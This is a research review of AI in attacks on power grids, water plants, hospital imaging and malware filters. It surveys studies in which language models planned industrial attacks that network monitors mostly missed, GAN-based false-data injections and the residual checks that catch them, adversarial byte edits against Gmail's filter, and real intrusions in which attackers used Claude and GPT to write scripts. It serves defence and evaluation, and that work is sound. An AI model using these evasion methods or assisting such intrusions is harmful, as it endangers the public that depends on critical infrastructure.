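News coverage in October 2026 that AI was getting better at attacking power and water systems came from research by Frenos, a cybersecurity company. Frenos gave ten AI models information about possible industrial targets and asked them to work out the steps towards a given objective (Sabin, 2026, *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*). Frenos ran nearly 17,000 tests, including 2,520 attempts at a complete attack plan.

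Three of the models produced a successful plan about 90% of the time. Three others, which Frenos considered frontier models, succeeded only 18% to 32% of the time. The best foreign open-weight model reached 36%, and the best American one 5%. Frenos did not name any of the models, so outsiders cannot investigate why some frontier models did so much worse than the top three, or whether refusals lowered their scores. A Frenos founder said the set-up was fairly simple and that better tools could have improved the results.

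These were tests of planning, and the results from PLCBench suggest that a plan will not always lead to damage. In PLCBench, 137 runs changed a relevant value in a controller, but 45% of those did not produce the lasting effect. Sabin mentions no AI system among the targets.

### Attacks with the monitors switched on

Kellerer and Hagenmeyer counted alarms at their test plant in Karlsruhe, Germany, which combines commercial control software with industrial controllers for a solar, a wind and a battery plant. A language model received the network layout and a list of signals, looked up recent readings, and planned which values to falsify and when. Other programs then carried out the plan while a commercial tool monitored the network traffic. The researchers later ran the recorded traffic through Zeek, an open-source monitor.

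They recorded 436 attacks, 212 of which used more than one attacking program at once. The table shows how many of the attackers' network connections each monitor flagged.

| Planning model | Attacks | Attacker connections | Flagged by commercial monitor | Flagged by Zeek | Attacks judged to have an impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 149 | 15 | 40% | 27% | 39% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 118 | 27 | 30% | 30% | 53% |
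| Claude Sonnet 4.6, first session | 69 | 23 | 30% | 30% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, second session | 46 | 23 | 30% | 30% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54 | 17 | 35% | 35% | 26% |

About two thirds of the connections went unflagged, but this is weak evidence of how well the language models planned the attacks. The monitors keep a list of known connections and protocols and report new ones. They do not examine the values inside the messages, which the models' attacks falsified, so they would not distinguish a subtle change from an absurd one sent over the same connection. The percentages are also shares of connections, not of attacks, and one connection could carry many attacks.

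Kellerer and Hagenmeyer based their impact scores on whether another language model, Mistral Small 4, found signs of modification in the readings during each attack compared with those before it. An attack counted as successful if at least one signal showed such signs. A crude falsification would therefore score well, while one that blended into normal operation would count as a failure, even though a stealthy attacker would prefer it. A visible change in a reading also doesn't show that the power plant reached the unsafe state the attacker wanted.

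The commercial monitor learns what is normal during a set-up period, so an intruder who is already connected becomes part of its baseline. This resembles the poisoning of an anomaly detector. But a list of known connections is much simpler than the trained detectors in the earlier experiments, so the attacks it misses don't show what those detectors would miss. Kellerer and Hagenmeyer have published 24 hours of labelled traffic, equipment logs and process readings, so other researchers can run a learned detector on the same attacks and count its alarms.

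## Tests of whether generated attacks look genuine

An attack can evade one detector and still look nothing like genuine data, so researchers also measure how closely a generator's output resembles a reference set. This set may contain normal readings, which a stealthy attacker would want to imitate, or other attacks. Those attacks are nearly always staged or simulated, in which case a close match is no evidence that the generated attacks resemble what real adversaries do.

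### Three measures of likeness

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares averages. If two sets of readings follow the same distribution, then any function of the readings has the same average in both. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) defines MMD as the largest difference in averages over a whole class $\mathcal{F}$ of functions:

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q) = \sup_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \big|\mathbb{E}_P[f] - \mathbb{E}_Q[f]\big|$$

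Nobody has to search through the functions, because the same quantity follows from the similarity $k$ between pairs of records:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ come from one set, and $y$ and $y'$ from the other. The result is large when records resemble others in their own set more than those in the other set. Razzaque and Hira compared 20 generators using a Gaussian similarity, with its width set to the median distance between records. *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021) notes that MMD behaves as a true distance with this kind of similarity, so it is zero only for identical distributions. This holds for complete distributions, but a few thousand samples may not reveal a small difference.

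The Wasserstein distance between two sets of records is the smallest average distance that the records in one set would have to move to turn it into the other. For a single meter, this is the average gap between the two sets of readings after sorting each by size. With many meters, the distance takes a lot of computation, so researchers often project the data onto random lines and average the results (the "sliced" version). Razzaque and Hira used it on their AC grid, where their estimates of MMD were unstable.

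The third measure comes from a classifier trained to tell generated records from genuine ones. Its discriminative score is the distance between its accuracy and 50%, so a score of zero means the classifier did no better than guessing. The result depends on the classifier. *AquaSense-ICS* (Neji, Fourati and Chaari Fourati, 2026) compared two ways of producing artificial data from a water-monitoring station. TimeGAN, a GAN designed for time series, scored 0.172. A method that drew individual readings at random from the recording scored better, at 0.037, even though it destroyed their order in time. A forecaster trained on the shuffled data also predicted real readings about as well as one trained on real data. Choosing a generator by these scores would therefore have favoured the random draws over TimeGAN.

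A likeness test also detects differences only in the data it examines. Hoque and colleagues ran a detector that used only packet headers on real control traffic from a public dataset. It caught 87% to 98% of the attacks that disrupted or replayed messages, but only 11% to 35% of those that altered the values inside them. Generated traffic with realistic headers could therefore pass a test that examines only headers, even if it carried impossible readings.

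### How a small difference disappears

Suppose that changing loads give one meter's readings a variance of 100 and the meter's noise adds 1. A generator that reproduces the loads perfectly but leaves out the noise will produce readings with a variance of 100 instead of 101. If both sets of readings follow normal distributions, the squared MMD is about 0.000005, far too small to detect with a few thousand readings. The Wasserstein distance is about 0.04, or 0.4% of the readings' standard deviation. A classifier given only this meter's readings would do hardly better than guessing.

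The difference is obvious in the residual, which is what remains of each reading after subtracting the part that the loads explain. The residual has a variance of 1 in the genuine data and zero in the generated data. State estimation routinely computes it.

### Why a generator drops the noise

Many generators learn by minimising squared error. For a given input $u$, the expected error of an output $g$ splits into two parts:

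$$\mathbb{E}\big[(z-g)^2 \mid u\big] = \big(g - \mathbb{E}[z \mid u]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(z \mid u)$$

The generator can't reduce the second part, so the total is smallest when it returns the conditional mean, $\mathbb{E}[z \mid u]$, which makes the first part zero. A reading is $z = h(x) + e$, where $h(x)$ is the value set by the grid's state and $e$ is the meter's noise. The generator can learn to predict $h(x)$ from its input, but if the input contains no information about the noise, the best prediction of $e$ is zero. Better training therefore makes the output smoother than the readings from any real set of meters.

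In the triangular grid with three meters, the first reading minus the second should equal the third, and the residual energy is

$$J = \frac{(z_1 - z_2 - z_3)^2}{3}$$

Let each meter's noise have a variance of 1. The three errors then contribute a total variance of 3, so $J$ averages 1. With a true state of (20, 10), the meters might read (20.8, 9.5, 10.1) and then (19.2, 10.9, 10.2), which gives $J$ of 0.48 and 1.20. A generator built to make the operator see a state of (24, 12) might send (24.1, 12, 12), which gives $J$ of only 0.003.

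One such snapshot is weak evidence, because genuine noise with a single spare reading produces a $J$ that low about 5% of the time. Larger grids give much stronger evidence. With 41 spare readings, genuine $J$ averages 41 and falls below 25 only about 2.5% of the time. The standard residual test flags only high values, because faulty meters make $J$ larger.

Some researchers have treated tiny residuals as a sign of a good attack. *Designing False Data Injection attacks penetrating AC-based Bad Data Detection System* (2020) reported residuals of about $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-8}$ against an alarm threshold of 53.67, and concluded that the attack data could pass as normal. Genuine meter noise would give values in the tens for a test with that threshold.

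### The noise-deficiency study

*Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (Liu, Wu and Liu, October 2026) tests whether this missing noise can be used to detect generated attacks. The attacker replaces all the readings passing between the substations and the control centre with generated ones, and has past readings from the grid but no wiring diagram or model of it.

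They took real load profiles from ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, scaled them to the 14- and 118-bus grids, and divided the total among the buses in fixed proportions. For each grid, they solved the full AC equations for 8,000 snapshots and added 1% random noise to every reading. The measurements are simulated, but the pattern of demand is real. The smaller grid had 68 readings and 27 unknowns, and the larger had 591 readings and 235 unknowns.

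Three published generators produced the attacks: a neural network that fills in all the readings from a small subset, an autoencoder that rebuilds a full set of readings, and an autoencoder combined with a GAN that generates its compressed codes. All three learned to produce readings by minimising squared error.

Liu and colleagues compared the standard residual test with a two-sided version, which raises an alarm if $J$ is above the 97.5th percentile of normal values or below the 2.5th. Both tests have a target false alarm rate of 5%. On the two grids, the actual rates were 4.5% and 4.4% for the standard test, and 4.0% and 4.1% for the two-sided test.

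| Grid and generator | Median $J$, normal | Median $J$, generated | Caught by standard test | Caught by two-sided test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14-bus, neural network | 40.2 | 7.7 | 3% | 93% |
| 14-bus, autoencoder | 40.2 | 10.0 | 1% | 89% |
| 14-bus, autoencoder with GAN | 40.2 | 1.9 | 5% | 92% |
| 118-bus, neural network | 354.7 | 16.0 | 4% | 99% |
| 118-bus, autoencoder | 354.7 | 12.4 | 5% | 99% |
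| 118-bus, autoencoder with GAN | 354.7 | 8.0 | 2% | 99% |

The residual energy of the generated attacks was too low by a factor of 4.0 to 44.4. Its variation was also concentrated in too few directions. On the 118-bus grid, normal residuals varied in the equivalent of 69 independent directions, and generated ones in fewer than three.

Learned detectors did worse than this simple check. Liu and colleagues trained three detectors on normal readings and classical attacks, which shift one or two state variables by 5%. The neural detector had an F1 score of at least 0.99 on classical attacks but 0.00 on all six generated sets, so it recognised none of the generated attacks. A decision-tree method scored 0.52 to 0.69, which Liu and colleagues call partial detection. But the test sets contained equal numbers of normal and attacked samples, so flagging every sample as an attack would have scored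 0.67.

Three standard outlier detectors also failed, even though they used the residuals. They flagged at most 6% of the attacks, about the same as their false-alarm rate. Outlier detectors flag points far from the centre of the normal data, but these attacks lie unusually close to it.

### How far the two-sided test can be trusted

The test adds almost no computing time because the control centre already calculates $J$. Checking $J$ against a second limit takes less than a microsecond, compared with about 45 milliseconds for the state estimate on the 118-bus grid. The operator needs normal readings to set the limits, but no examples of attacks.

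An attacker might try to stop training the generator as $J$ falls through the normal range. On the 14-bus grid, Liu and colleagues found that values of $J$ were then so spread out that the two-sided test still caught 61% of the autoencoder's attacks and 66% of the neural network's. By the time the standard test's detection rate had fallen to its false-alarm rate, the two-sided test was catching 75% and 89%, respectively.

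The results also depend on the type of noise. The team retrained the 14-bus autoencoder on readings with other kinds of noise and reset the limits each time. Detection fell to 85% and 76% for two distributions with more extreme errors, and to 70% when the errors of different meters were correlated. Meters that share equipment or a faulty calibration could have correlated errors, so this case may be more realistic than independent noise. The standard test also did badly with correlated errors, raising false alarms on 22% of normal readings.

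Dividing the total load in fixed proportions probably helped the test as well. Fixed proportions make the grid's state easy to compress, so an autoencoder can rebuild it accurately and leave very small residuals. On a grid where the loads of towns and factories vary independently, the generators would probably make larger errors, and some values of $J$ could rise into the normal range.

An attacker could try to evade the test by adding random noise to the generated readings. Liu and colleagues left attackers who adapt to the test for future work, so nobody knows how well it would hold up against them. Roughly the right amount of noise seems easy to estimate from past readings, and in the three-meter grid it would bring the average $J$ back to 1. The test also can't detect the classical attack, which adds $H\delta$ to live readings and so keeps their genuine noise. It is best seen as a way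 to catch careless uses of generators, including several published ones.

The same three researchers went on to test whether the limits survive a change in the grid's wiring, in *Topology-Transferable Detection of Deep-Learning False Data Injection Attacks Through Residual-Energy Separation* (2026). They proved that the average gap between normal and generated values of $J$ is at least

$$(1-c)\,\nu - b$$

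where $\nu$ is the number of spare readings, $c$ limits the variance of the generator's errors relative to meter noise, and $b$ limits the energy of its systematic errors. With 41 spare readings, $c = 0.1$ and $b = 2$, the gap is at least 34.9 however the lines are connected. The proof assumes that the generator suppresses noise, and the experiments did not measure $c$ or $b$.

A rule learned from $J$ on one layout had an average F1 score above 0.98 on other layouts of four test grids with 14 to 118 buses. On the 14-bus grid, a detector trained on the raw readings scored 0.75 on its own layout and zero on the others. Performance was again weak under correlated noise, with F1 scores of about 0.64 for a version that learned its limits from normal data. Although the attacks left clean residuals, they raised the typical error in the estimated flow on the worst-affected line of the 14-bus grid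 from 0.3 MW in normal operation to 4.9 MW, about 16% of the flow.

### Detectors that learn the generator's mark

The missing noise is also a problem for defenders who use generated attacks as training data. If every attack in the training set is too smooth, a detector can score almost perfectly by recognising smoothness, without learning anything about false values.

The October study shows how easily this could happen. With only 100 normal and 100 generated examples, a standard classifier trained on the residuals had an F1 score of at least 0.98 for every generator and grid. The classifier works well against those generators, but it would have nothing to detect in a classical attack, which has normal residuals. Liu and colleagues did not test it on classical attacks.

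This may also explain some earlier results. In the 300-bus experiment, detectors trained on an older GAN's output caught at least 99.9% of its attacks. They may have learned how that GAN's readings differ from normal ones, in which case their success would not carry over to another attacker. Published evasion rates can also overstate an attacker's strength, because a generator that evades the standard residual test may owe its success to smooth output that a second limit would expose.

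Staged attacks can also look artificial. A detector by Hoque and colleagues achieved a perfect F1 score on the false data injections in one public dataset, which pairs network traffic with grid measurements. They traced this score to how the dataset's creators made the injections, which raised the variation in current to about 11 standard deviations above normal. The generated attacks had the opposite problem of varying too little, and a detector trained on one kind could easily miss the other.

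None of these grid studies tested the detector on truthful readings put through the same smoothing process, which would be a useful control. If the detector raised alarms on those readings, it would have learned to recognise the smoothing rather than the attack. A similar mistake inflated the success rates of model inversion, where classifiers accepted images that merely contained patterns they associated with a person.

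### What scores lose without leakage

Even with realistic attacks, leakage can make a detector's score too high. A random split puts nearly identical neighbouring readings in both the training and test sets, so the detector can score well by memorising its training data.

Hoque and colleagues measured its effect in November 2026, using the same paired dataset, which contains normal operation and five types of attack, none produced by a generative model. They cut the recordings into 1,529 half-second windows and trained a random forest to classify each window as normal operation or one of the five attacks. They varied only how the data was divided. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the six classes.

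| How the data were divided | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Shuffled at random | 0.96 |
| Blocks of consecutive windows kept together | 0.93 |
| Training on the past, testing on the next block, from eight starting points | 0.88 |
| Training on the first 75% of each recording, testing on the rest | 0.80 |

Hoque and colleagues attribute only the first drop, of 0.03, to leakage. That drop is smaller than the 0.06 spread between blocks, so its exact size is uncertain. The larger losses come from drift, because conditions changed during the recordings and left the detector with data unlike its training set. Each recording lasted only minutes, so a detector in service for months might lose more.

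The other four types of model also did worse when they had to predict forward in time. Shuffling inflated the five types' scores by 0.05 to 0.12, more than the 0.03 that separated the best four in the forward test. A network that used several consecutive windows scored highest after shuffling, at 0.99, but came third in the forward test, at 0.87, so anyone comparing the models on shuffled data would have chosen the wrong one.

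Even 0.80 may be too high. Each type of attack was recorded in its own session, so the detector could have learned to recognise the session rather than the attack. Its two most important inputs were the number and total size of packets, which might reflect how busy the network was that day. Splitting the data by time cannot correct this, because each class still comes from a single session.

On other data, leakage is far more serious. Islam and Shihavuddin (2026), in *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection*, studied a widely used set of recordings from a laboratory power system. After a random split, 45.8% of the test rows had a near-copy in the training set. When they assigned whole files to either training or testing, the share fell to 5%, and the same model's macro-F1 fell from 0.905 to 0.594. Guessing would score about 0.50. Most of the drop came from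 normal events that the detector labelled as attacks.

Islam and Shihavuddin found no near-copies in their two simulated grids, where keeping whole days separate lowered scores by only 0.009 and 0.026. Leakage from near-copies may therefore matter less for the grid simulations in earlier experiments than for continuous recordings from a plant or network. In the water-monitoring data of Neji and colleagues, successive readings were usually one or two seconds apart. When the test data came from a later period, no model beat a rule that labeled everything normal, but the only attacks in that period were replay attacks, which are especially hard to spot.

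Reporting only macro-F1 can hide leakage between training and test sets. In *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026), a random split put traffic from the same recording session in both sets, which raised the share of attacks caught by up to 14 percentage points. Macro-F1 hardly changed because false alarms also rose.

Generated attacks can also cause leakage. One staged attack can produce thousands of variants, and a random split will put some in the training set and some in the test set. Researchers can avoid this by splitting the original attacks first and generating variants only from those in the training set. Testing on the output of a generator not used in training also helps, but only to a limited extent, because the three generators in the October study all left out the noise despite their different designs.

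## Evidence from systems in service: field tests, surveys and recorded attacks

Almost all results so far come from simulations, public datasets or test plants. The evidence from systems in service consists of a few field tests, surveys of the people who build AI systems, and reports on recorded attacks.

### Tumours added to scans and removed from them

Anyone who can alter a CT scan before the radiologist sees it can change the diagnosis. In *CT-GAN* (2019), Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues built a program to do this with lung scans. It cuts a small cube out of the scan, blanks the cube's centre, has a conditional GAN fill the gap to match the surrounding tissue, and pastes the cube back. One GAN, trained on tumours at least 10 mm across, fills the gap with a tumour. A second, trained on harmless specks under 3 mm, fills it with nearly healthy tissue.

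The team trained both GANs on 888 public scans. These contained only 169 growths of the right size, so the researchers flipped, shifted and rotated them to get 11,323 training examples. Resizing the cubes blurs the images, so the program adds random noise matching the original scan to hide the blur. The grid generators in the October 2026 study had no comparable step, and the missing noise showed that their output was synthetic.

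Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, then read 80 scans without knowing the purpose of the study. The team had added tumours to 30 of these scans and removed them from another 30. The team also ran the same scans through a screening model that had won a million-dollar competition in 2017.

| Reader | Added tumours: patients diagnosed with cancer, of 30 | Removed tumours: patients judged free of cancer, of 30 |
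|---|---|---|
| Radiologist 1 | 29 | 28 |
| Radiologist 2 | 30 | 27 |
| Radiologist 3 | 30 | 26 |
| Screening model | 30 | 26 |

The three radiologists made one wrong diagnosis in total on the 20 untouched scans. The paper states that the model misdiagnosed every patient whose scan was tampered with, but the published counts show that it still found cancer in four patients whose tumours the team had removed from the scans. The paper also gives the success rate for removals as 94% in one place and 95.8% in another. When removals are counted by patient, the radiologists missed 90% of them.

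The radiologists then read 20 more scans, knowing that some were fake. The attack still succeeded for 60% or 70% of the added tumours and 87% or 90% of the removed ones. The paper gives both figures in each case. The warning also made the radiologists suspect genuine scans.

Mirsky and colleagues compared the GAN with a simpler method, which pastes a real tumour from another patient into the scan. One radiologist looked at ten such fakes and ten genuine scans, and identified all ten fakes. The pasted tumours cut across airways and had the wrong noise. This radiologist knew that some scans were fake, so the fair comparison is with the GAN's 60–70% score against radiologists who also knew, not its near-perfect score in the blind trial. The GAN still clearly did better than the simpler method, whereas several generators for grids and water plants did not outperform crude alternatives.

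The team did not show the pasted tumours to the screening model, which might well have accepted them because they were pictures of real tumours. The experiment therefore shows that a generator helps to deceive radiologists, but not that an attacker needs one to deceive the model. The model's mistakes also differ from those in most evasion studies, because it correctly detected tumours in pictures that no longer accurately showed the patient.

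Part of the study tested access in a working hospital. With the hospital's permission, the researchers went in at night and hid a small computer on the connection between a CT scanner and the network. Installing it took 30 seconds. They then scanned a medical dummy and found that they could intercept and alter the images, which crossed the network unencrypted. Within ten minutes they had also collected the passwords of more than 27 staff. The hospital's imaging software supplier, which had over 2,000 installations, told the team that its customers did not encrypt this traffic because it was "not common practice".

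No altered scan of a real patient reached a doctor, and the screening model was not part of the hospital's system. The study showed in separate tests that an intruder could reach the images and that altered images can mislead their readers. Mirsky and colleagues recommend that scanners sign each image digitally, which would expose any later change, however realistic. The standard file format allows for such signatures, but the team had not seen a hospital use them.

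Other researchers have since tried to detect altered scans automatically. *Machine Learning based Medical Image Deepfake Detection* (2021), for example, compares several machine-learning methods. The generator and screening model in the 2019 study are now old, so its percentages are a poor guide to current products, but the weakness in the network did not depend on either model.

### A malware filter that its owner could repair

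In a more recent test, described in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) attacked the filter that checks Gmail attachments. The test involved neither a generative model nor infrastructure, but the filter protects a very large number of people. Most of the team worked at Google, and Gmail's managers had agreed to the test.

The filter first looks for known malware. A neural network called Magika then helps to identify each remaining file's type, such as PDF or spreadsheet, so the filter can send it to a specialised scanner. An attacker who makes Magika misidentify a malicious PDF does not have to evade the PDF scanner, because the file never reaches it.

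Google had published Magika's code and parameters, and Gmail was using the same version, so the researchers had white-box access. They used the model's gradients to choose which bytes to change, and changed only bytes that other programs ignore, such as those in comments, so the files still worked. Many studies of network traffic skip this problem-space condition. Across seven common file formats, changing 13 bytes was enough to fool Magika 90% of the time.

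Nasr and colleagues demonstrated the complete attack with a single malicious PDF, so that figure is not the share of malware that got through Gmail. They chose a PDF that popular antivirus programs missed, and removed the ".pdf" from its name because Gmail would otherwise have sent it straight to the PDF scanner. Gmail delivered the file to a second account the team controlled. The recipient's computer also had to recognise a file without an extension, which one version of Linux did.

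The researchers then tried to repair the filter by retraining it from a different random start, so that the working model would stay secret. This cut the success rate of an attacker who changed ten bytes, using one substitute model, from 90% to 35%, but attackers who trained several substitutes regained most of the loss. Training the network on adversarial examples protected it only against attacks that changed no more bytes than those examples did. It also reduced accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97% when the examples had ten changed bytes, and to below 90% when they had 15.

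Google adopted a different defence. Before a file reaches the network, the filter scrambles its bytes with a secret key, using one round of a standard encryption method. Attackers can still train substitute models, but without the key these learn different patterns. In the tests, an attacker with 512 substitutes had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file.

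This defence is unlikely to work in a water plant. Nasr and colleagues suspect that it succeeds because file types differ so much that the network can still tell them apart after scrambling. But an anomaly detector depends on small differences between readings, and scrambling would make 4.01 and 4.02 look unrelated.

The lesson about published models applies more readily to infrastructure. An operator who installs a freely available detector without retraining it gives every attacker white-box access. Google could protect every Gmail user at once by replacing one model, whereas water and power companies would each have to update their own, often through a supplier and during planned maintenance.

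Tests on live services can also give less alarming results than laboratory studies. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* examined attacks on image classifiers that companies offer online. Earlier papers had reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, but the attacks worked less well on these services. The study attributes the gap to several common mistakes in how researchers had measured the attacks.

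### What attackers do when a model is in the way

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues from universities and industry looked for evidence that criminals use the methods in academic papers. They concluded that attackers mostly use simple tactics, and that security teams have therefore given defences against adversarial examples a low priority. They also searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from an adversarial example or a gradient calculation.

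Apruzzese and colleagues then obtained data from a security company whose detector uses deep learning to recognise phishing pages. The NIST taxonomy describes the same case, in which attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images. In July 2022, people had to check about 9,000 pages that the detector could not classify with confidence, by the team's count (the taxonomy gives 4,600). Most of these pages simply looked unlike anything in the training data.

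The researchers examined only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. A well-optimised attack would make the detector classify a malicious page as harmless with high confidence, so the sample would have missed it. The case shows that crude tricks cause trouble for a commercial detector, but it is weak evidence that nobody uses better ones.

Another of their cases was Facebook's spam detection system, which checks events in several layers, some of which use machine learning. The first layers block attacks that rely on volume, such as sending thousands of slightly different queries. Deep learning is used mainly in the last layer, which few events reach. The sender gets no immediate response, so it is hard to tell which layer flagged an event. Most experiments with generators, by contrast, test one detector at a time.

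In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team used the fewest queries, 320, but was the last to submit its solution. The third-place team used 608 and was the first to submit. Both relied on their knowledge of web pages. Researchers usually measure an attacker's effort in queries, and by that measure the winner's method took less effort, but a criminal might prefer the one that took less time.

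Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 1,549 papers published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. They found 88 on attacks against machine learning or defences against such attacks. Of those, 78 covered only deep learning. Just three gave a cost in money, and none counted the attacker's working time.

The title of their paper overstates its evidence. The team ended its own conference presentation by asking whether real attackers compute gradients and answering, "We cannot prove it (yet)." The search was also four years ago, before language models could do much of the technical work. elShehaby and Matrawy still cited the paper's conclusion in May 2026 when they judged gradient attacks on network detectors impractical. But if the main obstacle is the time and skill an attack requires, cheap AI assistance could weaken that argument.

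### Who can reach the models

An attack also depends on what outsiders can see and change. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry about this. They recruited participants through social media, professional networks and online groups between April and July 2023. About 16% of participants worked in healthcare and 14% in cybersecurity, but the paper does not give separate figures for power or water companies.

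The table shows how many respondents said that a third party had the access an attack requires. Membership inference, which tests whether a particular record was in the training data, is the attack in the survey most similar to model inversion.

| Attack | Access required | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| White-box evasion | The model and its inputs | 4.1% |
| Black-box evasion | Inputs and outputs, not the model | 34.6% |
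| Direct poisoning | Training data | 6.6% |
| Membership inference | Inputs and outputs | 37.3% |

The 4.1% is about 11 people. All the percentages are shares of the whole sample, and many respondents skipped some questions, so the true rates could be somewhat higher.

Black-box evasion also requires enough queries. Of the respondents, 37% allowed outsiders no queries, 16% allowed fewer than 100, and 16% set no limit. Only 5% allowed between 100 and 1,000, the range that most of the black-box evasion papers in the comparison needed. A method that needs just over 1,000 queries would be possible against about 24% of the respondents' systems. One that needs millions, as IDSGAN probably would, is realistic only against systems with no limit.

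Outsiders rarely had direct access to training data, but many companies collect some of it from public sources, where an attacker could plant false records. About 30% of respondents used no public data, and 20% drew less than a tenth of their data from public sources. Grosse and colleagues compared this with a review of 16 poisoning papers, in which the attacks altered 10–30% of the training data in 13 papers and more in the other three. Few respondents drew 10–30% of their data from public sources. Poisoning a model that other companies adapt may be a more important route, since 48% of respondents said they adapt models made by someone else, and the attacker would not need access to their data.

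These figures describe access for third parties or the general public. An intruder inside a plant's network may be able to copy the historian's database and read the detector's alarms, even if the operator would have answered in the survey that outsiders have no access. The survey supports the view that many academic attacks assume too much access, but it does not show how much an intruder in a power or water company would have. Grosse and colleagues warn that the real threat may be greater than practitioners know.

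### The water utility in Monterrey

The best-documented attack in which AI played a major part took place in Mexico. An unknown attacker broke into nine federal, state and municipal bodies between December 2025 and February 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive. One was the water and drainage utility for the Monterrey area. The security company Gambit Security recovered a large collection of the attacker's files and asked Dragos, an industrial security company, to study the files concerning the utility.

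Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes more than 350 items, most of them malicious scripts written by AI. The attacker used Anthropic's Claude to plan the intrusion and to write and improve the tools, and OpenAI's GPT models to process the stolen data. One script ran to 17,000 lines. A program for controlling the compromised machines went from basic to polished in two days. The techniques were already public.

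In January 2026, an attacker who had broken into a utility's office network used Claude to survey it. The attacker had shown no prior interest in industrial equipment and little knowledge of it. Claude identified a server that linked the offices to the plant's control systems and rated it an important target. Claude then read the manufacturer's documentation, compiled a list of likely passwords and tried them automatically. None worked, and the security company Dragos found no evidence that the attacker had got into the control systems.

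The attacker used AI in this case, but Dragos mentions no AI system among the targets. The final obstacle was a login page, not a learned detector, so the case provides no evidence about evasion, poisoning or model inversion. It does show how much effort AI can save an intruder, and Dragos warns that attackers inside an office network can now find the way to a plant sooner. However, Dragos also says that current models add no new capabilities specific to industrial systems and that it has not seen AI disrupt infrastructure on its own.

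OpenAI disputes part of this account. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*, the company said that the attacker used other developers' models to carry out the campaign and GPT-4.1 to analyse and summarise the stolen material. It banned the accounts involved. OpenAI's statement agrees with Dragos on how each model was used, but presents GPT-4.1's role as analysis that also has legitimate uses.

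### Scripts aimed at Siemens controllers

In *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (August 2026), the NSA, CISA, the FBI, the US Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency warn of attacks on Siemens controllers. The agencies report that the attackers searched the internet for poorly protected controllers and used AI to write scripts from public information about the controllers' weaknesses. The attackers mainly targeted manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial buildings.

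The scripts could read from and write to the controllers. The agencies report no damage and think the attackers were probably studying particular sites and testing their methods in preparation for later disruption. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, at George Mason University, likewise describes the activity as mainly reconnaissance and testing, with no confirmed destructive attacks.

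Again, no AI system was the target. The attackers disguised the scripts as monitoring software to evade security staff, but the warning does not mention a learned detector that they evaded. AI systems could become targets if operators follow the agencies' advice to learn what normal communication with each controller looks like and raise an alarm at departures from it, such as commands outside maintenance hours. Once such detectors are common, attackers will have a reason to evade them.

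The warning came during a broader series of attacks on controllers. Greig reports that two weeks earlier, dozens of water utilities in at least 12 states had disclosed intrusions, allegedly by Iranian attackers. The agencies did not say who was behind the Siemens campaign, and there is no public evidence that AI-written scripts were used in all of these intrusions.

### Simulated and recorded attacks side by side

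The table compares four simulated attacks with three recorded ones. Two of the recorded attacks were on infrastructure, and these differ from most of the simulated attacks at nearly every stage.

| Attack | Entry point | Knowledge needed | Target | Method | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated: false readings on a 300-bus grid (Islam and colleagues) | Sensors at nine or more buses | Past readings from those sensors | Residual test and ten learned detectors | GAN with a physics penalty | 77–89% evasion, with demand misplaced in the operator's estimate |
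| Simulated: concealed tampering at a water test plant (Erba and colleagues) | Link between controllers and supervisory system | Normal readings | Learned anomaly detector | Autoencoder that makes readings look normal | Five physical attacks hidden when every sensor was under control |
| Simulated: altered CT scans (Mirsky and colleagues) | Hospital's imaging network | Public scans of other patients | Radiologists and a screening model | Conditional GAN | Wrong diagnosis in most cases |
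| Simulated: PLCBench (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues) | Direct connection to a controller | Description of the process and some live readings | Conventional controller | AI agent that writes its own programs | Lasting harm in 31% of runs |
| Recorded: phishing pages (Apruzzese and colleagues) | Public web | None of the detector's design | Commercial learned detector | Cropped, masked or blurred images | Detector uncertain, so people had to check |
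| Recorded: Monterrey water utility (Dragos) | Office network | Public documentation | Login page of a plant interface | AI-written scripts and password guessing | Data stolen, no breach of control systems found |
| Recorded: Siemens controllers (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) | Controllers reachable from the internet | Public information on known weaknesses | Conventional controllers | AI-written scripts disguised as monitoring tools | Reconnaissance and testing, no damage reported |

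The simulated attacks on grids and water plants begin with the attacker already controlling sensors or communication links deep inside the system, and PLCBench gave its agents a working connection to a controller. The Monterrey intrusion stopped before the attacker gained either kind of access. The Siemens campaign shows that some attackers do reach controllers, but by looking for badly protected ones.

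Laboratory and field evidence match most closely where attackers use AI as a tool. Cook, Stoica and colleagues had language models write scripts for controllers, and the Siemens attackers did much the same. Rashid and colleagues found mismatched libraries in about a fifth of the laboratory scripts, but this may be less of an obstacle in the field. The Siemens attackers chose one make of controller and kept revising their scripts, so they would probably have noticed such a mistake quickly.

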